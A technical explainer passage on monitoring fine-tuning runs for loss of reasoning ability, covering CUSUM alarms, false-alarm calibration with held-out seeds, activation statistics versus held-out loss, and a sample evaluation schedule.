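| After 300 healthy steps, then 600 on GSM8K at 8 times the learning rate | 816.7–817.4 |

A run's distance from the starting model is more useful when compared with that of successful runs at the same step. The GSM8K runs barely moved from the starting model, yet they became much worse at predicting general text, while the healthy runs moved farther.

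Kaplan made a similar choice for the medical models. The reference was the same model fine-tuned on correct advice only, which separates the effect of harmful content from the effect of fine-tuning. The unmodified model refused 87% of harmful requests, the model trained on correct advice refused 79%, and the model trained on harmful advice refused 62%. Comparing the last model with the unmodified one would have blamed harmful advice for a loss of 25 points instead of 16. (There were only 35 requests, so the 8-point difference between the first two models could be noise.)

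The training step matters because healthy runs can temporarily look unhealthy. In *Force without transmission* (2026), a study of rank collapse in deep networks, 24 of 26 healthy control runs fell below the collapse threshold in the first 160 steps, and all 24 recovered by step 550. The researchers delayed inducing collapse from the planned step 200 to step 1,500 so that they wouldn't mistake the early dip for induced collapse.

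### Checking that reference runs are healthy

A training run can fail even with an ordinary recipe, and counting a failed run as normal would distort the baseline. *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026) studied world models, which are networks that learn to predict an environment so that an agent can plan in it. Five of eight runs with identical code collapsed while their validation loss kept improving. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) pretrained language models of five sizes with ten seeds each. Two of the ten runs at the largest size, 410 million parameters, had sudden jumps in loss and ended with unusually low accuracy.

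*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a case in which the whole baseline was degraded. The researchers wanted to detect changes during long conversations and used conversations without a planned change as the baseline. Those conversations also deteriorated, starting from the first turn. In most configurations, no threshold for one of the measures met the target of 5% false alarms.

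So the developer needs a reasoning test to decide which runs can serve as references, and the test's settings matter. When Kaplan let the model trained on 75% harmful advice reason before answering, its answers about resources and influence were statistically indistinguishable from those of the model trained on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, its rate of acceptable answers was 30 percentage points lower. That difference was in behavior rather than ability, but a run could likewise pass a reasoning test in one setting and fail it in another.

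### Branching and holding out a seed

Wang's protocol has five steps:

1. Train three copies of Qwen3-0.6B on general instruction data for 300 steps, each with its own seed.
2. Save each copy and continue it in four separate branches of 600 steps: one healthy, and one for each of the three harmful kinds of training described in the last section.
3. Measure five statistics every 10 steps on the same probe text.
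4. Take the healthy branches of two seeds and use them to set each statistic's normal mean, standard deviation and alarm threshold.
5. Test the monitor on all four branches of the third seed. Repeat until each seed has been the third one.

Branching gives every harmful run a known point at which the training changed. If the healthy and harmful runs had used different recipes from step 0, the monitor would only have had to distinguish two groups of runs, without detecting a change within any run.

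Each branch also inherits the optimiser's state, which includes running averages of past gradients. Resetting those averages could itself disturb training. *Reward Observability* reports that when they were reset partway through two healthy runs, one run got moderately worse and the other was unaffected.

The third seed tests the threshold on a run the developer didn't use to set it. If a developer raises the threshold until no healthy run crosses it, those runs will produce zero false alarms even if the statistic is a random number.

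A new healthy run that wasn't used to set the threshold can test it for false alarms. If the threshold is the highest value from two healthy calibration runs, and all three runs are equally likely to have the highest value, the new run has a one-in-three chance of crossing the threshold. With 19 calibration runs, the chance falls to one in 20.

Kalinowski's index rose some epochs before performance dropped, but Wang points out that Kalinowski gives no calibrated rule for stopping a run. Without a threshold there is no false-alarm rate to test, so it is unknown how often such a rise would occur in a healthy run.

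### The CUSUM test

A simple alarm that goes off when one reading is far enough from normal tends to miss a small change that persists. Wang used CUSUM (cumulative sum), a test that adds up deviations over time. E. S. Page published it in 1954, and factories use it to monitor production.

First convert each reading to z, the number of standard deviations above the healthy mean. Then update a running sum:

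Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k).

The slack, k, is how far a reading can deviate without increasing the sum, S. The sum never goes below zero, so a long run of low readings can't hide a later rise. The alarm goes off when S exceeds a threshold, h. The example below uses k = 0.5 and h = 5.

| Reading | z | z − k | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
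| 4 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 6.2 |

The sum crosses the threshold at the fifth reading, although every reading is less than 3 standard deviations from normal. To detect a fall as well, the developer runs a second sum with −z instead of z.

The usual advice is to set k to half the size of the change the test should detect quickly. The textbook chapter *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* compares CUSUM at these settings with an alarm for any single reading beyond 3 standard deviations. The table shows the average number of readings before an alarm when both tests check for rises and falls.

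| True shift in the mean | Single reading | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 1 standard deviation | 43.9 | 10.4 |
| 3 standard deviations | 2.0 | 2.6 |

CUSUM detects the small shift about four times as fast and has fewer false alarms. For the large shift it is slightly slower.

Even under ideal conditions, a false alarm every 465 readings isn't especially rare. One of Wang's branches has about 60 readings, so a healthy branch of that length would raise a false alarm roughly 12% of the time for each statistic. Wang used much higher thresholds, from 12 to 20.

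The figure of 465 also holds only if the developer knows the true mean and standard deviation and the readings are independent, but neighbouring checkpoints are strongly correlated. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026), which treats monitoring as a trade-off between false alarms and slow detection, suggests looking for a change in how each reading depends on the earlier ones. That would account for the correlation, but the developer would still need healthy runs to establish the normal pattern.

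### How an undamaged run sets off the alarm

At the branch point, one of Wang's three seeds had a centred RankMe of 814.2, while the other two had 812.9 and 813.1. With a baseline near 813.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the first seed is already 2.4 standard deviations above the baseline. After subtracting the slack of 0.5, each reading adds about 1.9 to the sum. If the offset stays the same, the sum reaches 11.4 at the sixth reading and passes a threshold of 12 at the seventh, when it reaches 13.3.

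The real alarm on this seed came at step 60, which would be the seventh reading if Wang took the first at the branch point.

A higher threshold only delays the alarm. A threshold of 20 would be crossed at the eleventh reading, and avoiding an alarm for all 60 readings would require a threshold of at least 114. Raising the slack above 2.4 would stop the sum from growing and probably wouldn't have hidden the worst damage, since the branches with an excessive learning rate ended 9 to 33 standard deviations below their values at the branch point. But a developer who chooses the slack after seeing the held-out run has used that run for calibration and needs another to test the result.

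The underlying mistake is to use variation within a run to estimate the differences between runs. Two runs are too few to estimate those differences reliably. The two calibration seeds happened to be close together, giving an estimated standard deviation between seeds of only 0.14, but including the third seed raises the estimate to 0.7.

In industrial quality control, *An Adaptive Upper One-Sided Cumulative Sum Control Chart with Joint Parameter Optimization* (2026) recommends at least 100 calibration samples for a firm guarantee about false alarms. With 25 samples, a chart designed to average 30 readings before a false alarm averaged between about 24 and 31. Wang's roughly 120 healthy readings per test meet that recommendation, but they come from two runs, so the sample size for differences between runs is only two.

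All three held-out healthy runs raised false alarms. Wang then tried subtracting each run's reading at the branch point from its later readings, so that only the change since then counted.

| Held-out healthy run | False alarm, original protocol | False alarm, change since branch point |
|---|---|---|
| Seed 0 | step 60 | none |
| Seed 1 | step 460 | step 140 |
| Seed 2 | step 450 | step 240 |

The correction fixed the run with the large offset, but in the other two runs the false alarms came earlier. Subtracting the starting value can't remove differences in how fast healthy runs drift, and it adds any error in that value to every later reading. If the reading at the branch point is 1 standard deviation too low, every later reading looks 1 standard deviation too high, and the sum passes 12 at the 25th reading. Averaging several readings around the branch point would reduce this error. Wang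 also added the correction after seeing the results, so even the one success needs confirmation on new seeds.

After the correction, the monitor raised no false alarms before step 140 and detected all the harmful branches within 60 steps. A developer could perhaps use it for the first 100 steps after a deliberate change, such as a switch to new data. In an ordinary run, damage can begin at any time, so the monitor would have to run much longer without a false alarm.

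### The cost of running many tests

Wang's monitor used centred RankMe, effective rank, k₉₅, mean pairwise similarity and a measure of how unevenly the variance is spread over directions. It tested each for a rise and a fall, and any of these ten one-sided tests could raise the alarm. Using more tests makes a false alarm more likely, as does testing checkpoints repeatedly.

The exact increase is hard to calculate because all five statistics describe the same activations, so the tests aren't independent. But the probability that at least one test gives a false alarm can't exceed the sum of the ten separate probabilities. The developer can therefore keep the overall probability at or below 5% by setting each test's false-alarm probability to 0.5%.

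It takes about 600 healthy runs without an alarm to show with 95% confidence that a test meets this limit of 0.5% per run. If the test's true false-alarm rate were 0.5%, the chance of seeing no alarms in 600 runs would be 0.995⁶⁰⁰, or just under 5%. The same 600 runs can be used for all ten tests. With two calibration runs, the measured rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

Wang ran a simulation with 12 independent statistics and two calibration series, and set each threshold so that neither series crossed it. The false-alarm rate on new healthy data was between 4% and 58% for the individual statistics and 98.5% for the monitor as a whole. The monitor's rate is close to the 99.2% from the one-in-three calculation, 1 − (2/3)¹², and at that rate three false alarms in three runs are unsurprising.

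Calibrating the monitor as a single test takes fewer runs than calibrating each of the ten sums separately. The developer divides each sum by a scale fixed in advance and records the largest value that any of them reaches during a run. The threshold is the highest value recorded across the calibration runs. With 59 healthy runs, the developer can be 95% confident that the whole monitor's false-alarm rate is at most 5%.

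With 19 runs, the false-alarm rate would average 5%, but the developer's particular threshold could have a much higher rate. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) makes this distinction for factory charts and adds that estimating the limit can make early false alarms more likely even when it lengthens the average time to a false alarm.

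This many runs is practical for a small model. One of Wang's branches takes 9 to 13 minutes on a single GPU, so 59 healthy branches would take 9 to 13 hours and 600 would take about four to five days, not counting the shared training before each branch. For a model that takes a week to fine-tune on many GPUs, even 19 extra runs would be impractical.

Comparisons between monitors also depend on having enough healthy cases. Mullett (2026), in *Benchmarking Recursive-Collapse Warning Claims Under Matched False-Positive Control*, accepted a detector only if its false-alarm rate was between 3% and 7%. One test used 38 quiet periods and 16 crises in financial markets. Each quiet period with a false alarm added 2.6 percentage points to the rate, so a detector could pass only if it gave false alarms in exactly two of the 38, and no detector did. One detector gave a warning in 4 of the 16 crises,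 but it also gave one in 14 of the 38 quiet periods.

*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes a monitor calibrated on a larger set of runs, covering four models and four datasets with three seeds each. The monitor uses activations to predict how often a fine-tuned model will give harmful answers to unrelated questions, and raises an alarm when the prediction reaches 6%. In tests on 36 other runs, it gave five false alarms, or 2.0% of the checkpoints at which the model was still below 6%. All five came from runs that later crossed 6%.

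The monitor raised no alarms in the 12 runs that stayed harmless. That is much better than Wang's result, although with only 12 runs the true false-alarm rate could still be up to 22% per run. The task may also have been easier, because this monitor was trained on labelled examples of the harm it was meant to detect, while Wang's monitor was calibrated only on healthy runs. The result shows that careful calibration is possible, but it doesn't show that the same approach would work for lost reasoning, since this monitor was detecting harmful answers.

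### With only one expensive run

A team with enough compute for only one full run can still make short branches from it. For example, it could save a checkpoint a tenth of the way through and continue it five times, each for 5% of the full length and with the training data in a different order. This adds 25% to the compute. The branches share the main run's history, so they avoid the kind of offset that spoiled Wang's first test.

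Five branches can't establish a low false-alarm rate, since a healthy continuation would have a one-in-six chance of drifting more than all five. They also show normal drift only for that stage of training, so the team would need new branches if the learning rate or the data changed much.

Smaller models are another possible source of reference runs. Van der Wal and colleagues summarised the weights at each checkpoint with statistics such as their size and spread, then used a hidden Markov model to sort the checkpoints into five training stages. When they learned the stages from models with 31, 70 or 160 million parameters, the time each 410-million-parameter run spent in each stage accounted for 96–97% of the variation in final accuracy across those runs. When they learned the stages from the 14-million-parameter model, it accounted for only 18%.

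This is less helpful for a single run than it looks. The regression used the final accuracies of the ten large runs, and two very bad runs accounted for much of the variation. The researchers also standardised every statistic across the ten seeds of each model size, which a team with one run can't do. Reliable predictions needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, too late to save much computation. The statistics also described weights during pretraining, so it is still unknown whether activation thresholds carry over between model sizes during fine-tuning.

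The team might also estimate normal variation from the run itself. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter models with different starting weights and data orders. Benchmarks whose scores varied a lot between the last few checkpoints of one run also tended to vary a lot between runs, with an R² of 0.82 for different starting weights and 0.86 for different data orders. The team can therefore use checkpoint-to-checkpoint noise to find out which measures are noisy with little extra compute. But the two kinds of variation aren't necessarily equally large. In Wang's healthy runs, the difference between seeds was larger than the variation within a seed, so a threshold based on within-seed variation would have been too low.

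Using the early part of the run as its own baseline also delays the first possible alarm. In the study of conversation history, one monitor had to collect readings first and couldn't raise an alarm before turn 40, but the first planned change came at turn 34. If damage begins during the baseline period, the monitor may classify it as normal.

The team should be wary of patterns found in a single run. An earlier version of *Reward Observability* reported a correlation from one run that didn't hold up when the researchers trained more.

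A poorly calibrated monitor does less harm if its alarm triggers a reasoning test instead of stopping the run. With the test sizes from the earlier example, a false alarm would then waste 25.6 million generated tokens instead of a week of training. The team should still test at regular intervals, because a monitor with an uncertain false-alarm rate usually has an uncertain rate of missed damage too.

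## Comparing monitors with held-out loss and capability tests

An activation alarm that triggers a reasoning test is useful only if it comes earlier than the alternatives or detects damage they miss. The main alternatives are held-out loss, which takes about the same computation, and a small reasoning test, which takes more. In the most direct comparison available, held-out loss usually raised the alarm first.

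### Detecting damage and warning of it

A monitor can be almost perfect at detecting failures and still be poor at predicting them. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, distinguish three tasks for failures that begin at a particular token while a model is writing an answer:

- **response classification**, deciding whether a finished answer failed;
- **failure detection**, raising an alarm once the failure is under way;
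- **early warning**, raising an alarm before the failure begins.

The same distinction applies to fine-tuning if we replace the answer with a training run and the tokens with checkpoints. The failure then begins at the first checkpoint where reasoning accuracy has fallen and stays low.

De Negri and colleagues studied repetition loops, in which a model repeats itself until it reaches the length limit. Their monitors were linear probes that read the activations at every token. They set each probe's threshold so that at most 5% of healthy answers in a calibration set triggered an alarm, then ran the probe on new answers. For comparison, they calculated how often an alarm at a random token would come before the loop.

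| Model | Loops that raised an alarm | Share of these alarms before the loop | Same share for random alarms | Median first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 100% | 66% | 25% | 172 tokens before |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 59% | 34% | 137 tokens before |
| Mistral 7B | 99% | 26% | 17% | 108 tokens after |

The Mistral probe detected nearly every loop, but usually too late to prevent it. AUROC, the standard score for classifiers, doesn't measure whether detection comes in time. It is the probability that a failed answer gets a higher score than a healthy one, and it was above 0.99 for all three probes. It was also above 0.99 for a rule that flags only the last token of an answer that reaches the length limit, when the loop has already used up the rest of the answer.

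Comparing monitors with random alarms also matters for fine-tuning, because a monitor tested only on runs with late damage could seem to give early warnings without measuring anything relevant. For example, if damage begins at step 1,500 of a 2,000-step run, an alarm at a random step has a 75% chance of coming before it.

### Lead time over held-out loss

Wang compared the five-statistic monitor from the last section with a simple alarm on held-out loss, which went off when the loss was 3 standard deviations above its healthy mean. Both alarms used the same probe text and the same two healthy runs for calibration, and both took a measurement every 10 steps. The table gives steps after the branch point, and a negative lead means the activation alarm went off after the loss alarm.

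| Harmful training | Activation alarm | Loss alarm | Lead of the activation alarm, by seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excessive learning rate | 10–20 | 10 | 0, −10, −10 |
| Eight repeated examples | 20–30 | 20–30 | +10, −10, 0 |
| GSM8K, 8 times the learning rate | 20–60 | 10 | −10, −20, −50 |

The activation alarm came before the loss alarm in one of the nine branches, at the same time in two and after it in six. That one lead was 10 steps, the shortest the experiment could measure, and it disappeared when Wang subtracted each run's value at the branch point to reduce false alarms.

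Unlike the activation monitor, the loss alarm also raised no false alarms on the held-out healthy runs. Comparing the two at equal false-alarm rates would require raising the activation monitor's threshold, which would make it even slower.

However, these branches left little time for an early warning. Each began with an abrupt change, and the loss crossed its threshold at one of the first three measurements. Damage that builds up over thousands of steps might leave more time, but Wang didn't test that kind of damage.

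The apparent lead also depends on how much damage counts as the event. When choosing the learning rate for the GSM8K branches, Wang used a stricter criterion, a loss 0.30 above that of the healthy branch. The three branches met it after 220, 190 and 220 steps. By this criterion, the activation monitor gave 160 to 200 steps of warning and the ordinary loss alarm gave 180 to 210, so the long warning came from choosing a late event.

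Another limitation is that Wang used held-out loss both as a competing monitor and as the measure of damage. An activation monitor that detected lost reasoning before the loss changed would have received no credit for it. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, when they tested whether training logs from before the failures could distinguish 100 failed runs from 200 healthy ones. With one false alarm allowed for every five healthy runs, the best monitor caught 41% of the failures, excluding a threshold on KL divergence. That threshold did better, but they treated it separately because it used the same criterion that had labelled 38 of the runs as failures. Wang's result shows that the activation statistics didn't reliably predict a rise in loss, but not whether they would predict a fall in reasoning accuracy.

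Activation statistics don't save computation compared with held-out loss either. To measure loss, the developer runs the probe text through every layer, multiplies the final activations by the output matrix, and looks up the probability of each next token. This calculation already produces the activations. A monitor that used only layer 14 of 28 could stop halfway, but Wang's monitor used the last layer and also had to compute a covariance matrix and its eigenvalues.

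### Lead times for other kinds of failure

*Trait-space Monitoring* reported a low false-alarm rate, as the last section described, and also measured how early its monitor raised alarms. Of 24 runs that became harmful, the monitor raised an alarm before the behaviour crossed its threshold in 4, at the same checkpoint in 16 and after it in 4. The mean lead was 0.4 steps. The paper therefore recommends the monitor mainly for low-compute screening, with a full behavioural test after each alarm.

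The same experiment does show that activations can carry information that training loss lacks. The best monitor, which used seven directions chosen for traits such as honesty and harmlessness, missed 1.8% of harmful checkpoints. A monitor that used training loss missed 47%, and one that used only the size of the activation change missed 24%. But the best monitor learned from labelled harmful runs, so a comparable monitor for reasoning would need labelled examples of lost reasoning. It would also have to beat held-out loss, which wasn't among the paper's comparisons.

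In RL, some signals in training logs have given longer warnings of collapse. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) trained language-model agents on household tasks in a text-based environment. A combination of signals gave warnings 73, 53 and 13 steps before three collapses. The paper dates each collapse to the first validation test where the success rate was 6.5% or lower and did not later recover, so performance may already have been falling for some time.

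One of the signals was output entropy, which is low when the model puts most of its probability on a few tokens. Used alone, it gave false alarms in three situations. In one, entropy fell to 0.04 just before the success rate jumped from 28% to 59%. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports a case where low entropy did accompany real damage. Between steps 50 and 200 of GRPO, entropy fell by 62% and pass@10 fell from 0.53 to 0.18. Because both fell over the same interval, these figures show that entropy can detect damage, but not that it can give early warning.

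### When an alarm marks a trade-off

In Wang's GSM8K branches, loss fell on unseen mathematics problems, where the geometric mean probability of the correct next token rose from 25% to 33%. Loss rose on general instructions, where that probability fell from 7.6% to 5.1%.

Whether the developer should stop such a run depends on what the model is for. A developer building a mathematics tutor might accept the trade-off, while one building a general assistant probably wouldn't. The alarm correctly detected a change, but no activation threshold can determine whether the change was worthwhile.

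Measuring loss on both kinds of text helps distinguish a trade-off, where the model improves on one and gets worse on the other, from a general decline. With the excessive learning rate, loss rose on both, so the model had become worse overall. The direction of the activation alarm separates the two cases less clearly, because centred RankMe also fell at first in two of the three GSM8K runs.

The direction of change did identify the runs on repeated examples, in which centred RankMe rose and so never triggered an alarm for a fall. Wang sees this kind of diagnosis as the main contribution of the activation statistics. It could save a developer some time finding a fault, although checking the training data for duplicates would find this one more directly.

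### The Collapse Index

Kalinowski makes the strongest claim that activation statistics give early warning. The Collapse Index links each sentence's activation vector to its nearest neighbours and tracks how the resulting network changes between epochs. It combines the number of connected pieces and holes, how much of the network's structure changes, and how easily small movements would destroy its loops.

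Kalinowski reports a lead of 4 to 5 epochs in two small sentence encoders, found by shifting the index relative to the performance scores by different numbers of epochs and taking the shift with the strongest correlation. This lead is not the time between an alarm and a drop, and the method can find a lead where there is none. If the index rises in a straight line while performance falls in a straight line, their correlation is −1 at every shift, so the best shift is arbitrary. Real curves aren't perfectly straight, but training often produces smooth trends that correlate well over a range of shifts. Most of the best configurations for the two encoders had a lead of exactly six epochs, which may have been the largest shift tested.

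The results also depended on the settings. For each layer, Kalinowski tried 30 combinations of how many neighbours to connect and how many points to update. In about a third of the configurations for the two encoders, the correlation was at least as strong without any shift. In BERT, the average correlation at the best shift ranged from 0.31 to 0.59 across layers. These correlations are positive, so a higher index tended to come before better performance, whereas a warning would have to come before worse performance.

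Kalinowski's training conditions were also unusual, with 30 epochs at a constant learning rate of 0.001, which is 20 to 50 times the usual rate for fine-tuning BERT. The constant rate made the changes in activations easier to interpret, but activations would probably change more slowly in a normal run.

The index has no stopping rule or false-alarm rate, and it may also be hard to compute during training. The paper standardises each component of the index within a run. If the standardisation uses the mean and standard deviation of the whole run, the value at epoch 10 depends on later epochs.

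Wang's and Kalinowski's results don't directly contradict each other, because the two studies used different statistics, models, tasks and definitions of lead. Wang's comparison is more relevant to a developer because Wang fixed the thresholds in advance and included held-out loss. Testing the Collapse Index the same way would show whether its reported lead still appears.

### What held-out loss can miss

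Held-out loss did well in Wang's comparison, but low loss on ordinary text doesn't guarantee that a model can still reason. Loss is an average over tokens, while a long solution can fail because of one wrong token.

Suppose one token in every hundred is a reasoning step, and the model's probability of getting it right falls from 0.99 to 0.97. The loss on that token rises by ln(0.99/0.97), or 0.02, so the average loss rises by only 0.0002. Wang's alarm required a rise of about 0.03. Even if every token were a reasoning step, the average loss would rise by 0.02, too little to trigger the alarm. Yet the success rate on twenty-step problems would fall from 82% to 54%, as in the first section's example. Real damage usually affects other tokens too, which makes it easier to detect, but a small loss confined to reasoning could easily go unnoticed.

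The choice of text also matters. In the artificial-grammar experiments of Luo and colleagues, fine-tuning used only some of the rules that the model had learned. They measured loss on three kinds of sequence:

- On sequences made with the kept rules, loss fell smoothly.
- On sequences made with the deleted rules, it rose as soon as the model stopped producing them.
- On sequences with deleted rules in the context but kept rules leading to the last token, it stayed near the best possible value for much longer.

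A developer who measured only the first kind would have seen nothing wrong. The loss on the third kind started to rise at about the same time as the model's internal representation of the deleted rules changed, long after its output had. An alarm on that representation would therefore have been late by orders of magnitude. The delay also grows at lower learning rates. Halving the learning rate roughly doubles the time until the output changes but quadruples the time until the representation does. (This measure compared the representations of deleted and kept rules, so a broader measure of drift might have responded earlier.)

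Loss can sometimes give useful warning of damage to reasoning. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, the training loss at the second update of a new task had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the later fall in reasoning accuracy across ten models, compared with only 0.26 for the loss at the first update. One model's accuracy fell from 61.7% to 45.1% after two updates and to 3.1% after twenty, so the signal came after the damage had begun but before most of it. When the new task used instruction data, however, the loss did not jump, and reasoning ability still eroded.

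A developer can make held-out loss more relevant by also measuring it on saved solutions to long problems, especially on the tokens that state intermediate results. As with activations, though, loss on a saved solution doesn't show whether the model would reach those steps by itself.

Activation statistics might catch some of what held-out loss misses, but no published study appears to have tested this by measuring how far in advance an activation monitor warns of falling accuracy on reasoning problems sorted by difficulty. *Towards Eliminating Catastrophic Forgetting in the Curriculum Learning of Math Reasoning Tasks* (2026) sorts GSM8K and MATH problems by difficulty and measures accuracy at each stage of training, but does so to test a method for reducing forgetting. Wang measures lead times but doesn't test whether the models can solve problems. A study combining the two would need to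 take both measurements at the same checkpoints, score each difficulty level separately, and fix the alarm thresholds in advance.

### Choosing what to measure

The table compares the main options. The token counts assume 8,000 tokens per answer, with 4 answers to each of 100 problems in a small test and 16 answers to each of 200 problems in a full test.

| Measure | Cost per checkpoint | Labels needed | Damage it can miss | Proper use |
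|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation statistics | One pass over the probe text | None to measure, but a reasoning test must confirm that reference runs are healthy | Loss of small but important directions; damage in the output embeddings | Prompting a test; helping to diagnose a failure |
| Output KL | The same pass, plus the starting model's predictions | None | Changes on text unlike the probe text; it also can't distinguish gains from losses | Comparing similar runs; prompting a test |
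| Held-out loss | The same pass | None | Rare errors in long solutions; failure to finish an answer | Default alarm for broad damage |
| Small, frequent task test | 3.2 million generated tokens | Correct answers | Falls of less than about 5 points; untested abilities | Regular checks; following up alarms |
| Full evaluation | 25.6 million generated tokens | Correct answers | Small falls; untested abilities | Deciding whether a run is damaged |

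In Xia's image experiments, accuracy on only 1,000 labelled pictures after the first epoch had a rank correlation of 0.967 with how much ability each run retained at the end. CKA on unlabelled pictures reached 0.959. The labelled test had an advantage because its pictures came from the benchmark it was predicting. Even so, this result gives developers who have suitable problems with known answers little reason to rely on CKA instead.

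A written test also shows how the model reaches its answers. *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning* (2025) tested models every 50 training iterations. Accuracy on the training task rose even as the share of correct and complete reasoning fell. Performance in other domains began to drop rapidly when the reasoning began to shorten. Recording answer length during a task test takes very little extra work, but shorter reasoning is only a reason to look more closely.

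Developers can combine frequent small tests with occasional full ones. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Mathematical Reasoning Finetuning through Mixed Training* (2025) used the same 1,000 examples from each validation set every 500 steps, then the complete sets at the end. It tested both mathematics and logical inference but chose the best checkpoint by mathematics accuracy alone. A developer who wants to preserve older abilities should also use scores on those abilities to choose the checkpoint.

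### A schedule for a 2,000-step run

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model for 2,000 steps and wants to preserve its ability to solve long problems. Before fine-tuning, the model solves 62% of the test problems.

| When | What the developer measures | What an alarm or a fall triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Full test, once to select problems and once for the baseline; predictions and activations on the probe texts | – |
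| Every 50 steps | Held-out loss on general text and saved solutions, output KL, two activation statistics | Save the checkpoint and run the small test |
| Every 200 steps, except steps 1,000 and 2,000 | Small test | Repeat at the next checkpoint, then run the full test if the fall persists |
| Steps 1,000 and 2,000 | Full test | Run recovery tests and decide whether to return to an earlier checkpoint |

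The eight small tests together generate 25.6 million tokens, as many as one full test. Adding the four scheduled full tests brings the total to 128 million. Running the full test every 200 steps, plus twice before training, would take 307 million. The small test has a margin of error of about 5 points if the model has about a 60% chance of solving each problem and the baseline uses 16 answers per problem.

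At step 350, an activation statistic crosses its threshold while held-out loss and output KL remain normal. The developer runs the small test, the model scores 61%, and training continues. The false alarm used 3.2 million tokens.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a healthy training run that its developers nearly stopped. They were using RL to train a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, and 70% of steps showed zero reward and zero loss. They had already written the order to stop the run when they found that the model was learning steadily from the other steps. On the zero-reward steps, every answer in each group was wrong, so the model could learn nothing from comparing them.

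At step 1,150 of the invented run, loss on saved solutions crosses its threshold, although loss on general text is normal. The model scores 54% on the small test, then 53% at step 1,200. It also scores 53% on the full test at step 1,200, down from 62% at step 1,000. The developer returns to the checkpoint from step 1,000 and resumes training with a lower learning rate.

Without the alarm, the scheduled small test at step 1,200 would have found the same fall, so the alarm gained 50 steps. An alarm can't gain more than the time until the next scheduled test that would detect the damage. An early warning is therefore of little use unless tests take too much time or compute to run often.

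The developer runs the full tests at steps 1,000 and 2,000 even if the monitor raises no alarm, because the absence of an alarm may be only weak evidence that a run is healthy. Suppose 10% of runs fail and a monitor performs as well as the best one in the main comparison by Zhao and colleagues, catching 41% of failures and raising a false alarm on 20% of healthy runs. Of 1,000 runs, 779 would raise no alarm, of which 720 would be healthy and 59 would fail. A run with no alarm would therefore have a 7.6% chance of failing, only slightly below the 10% for all runs. The full tests can find some of those failures and help the developer count how many the monitor missed.
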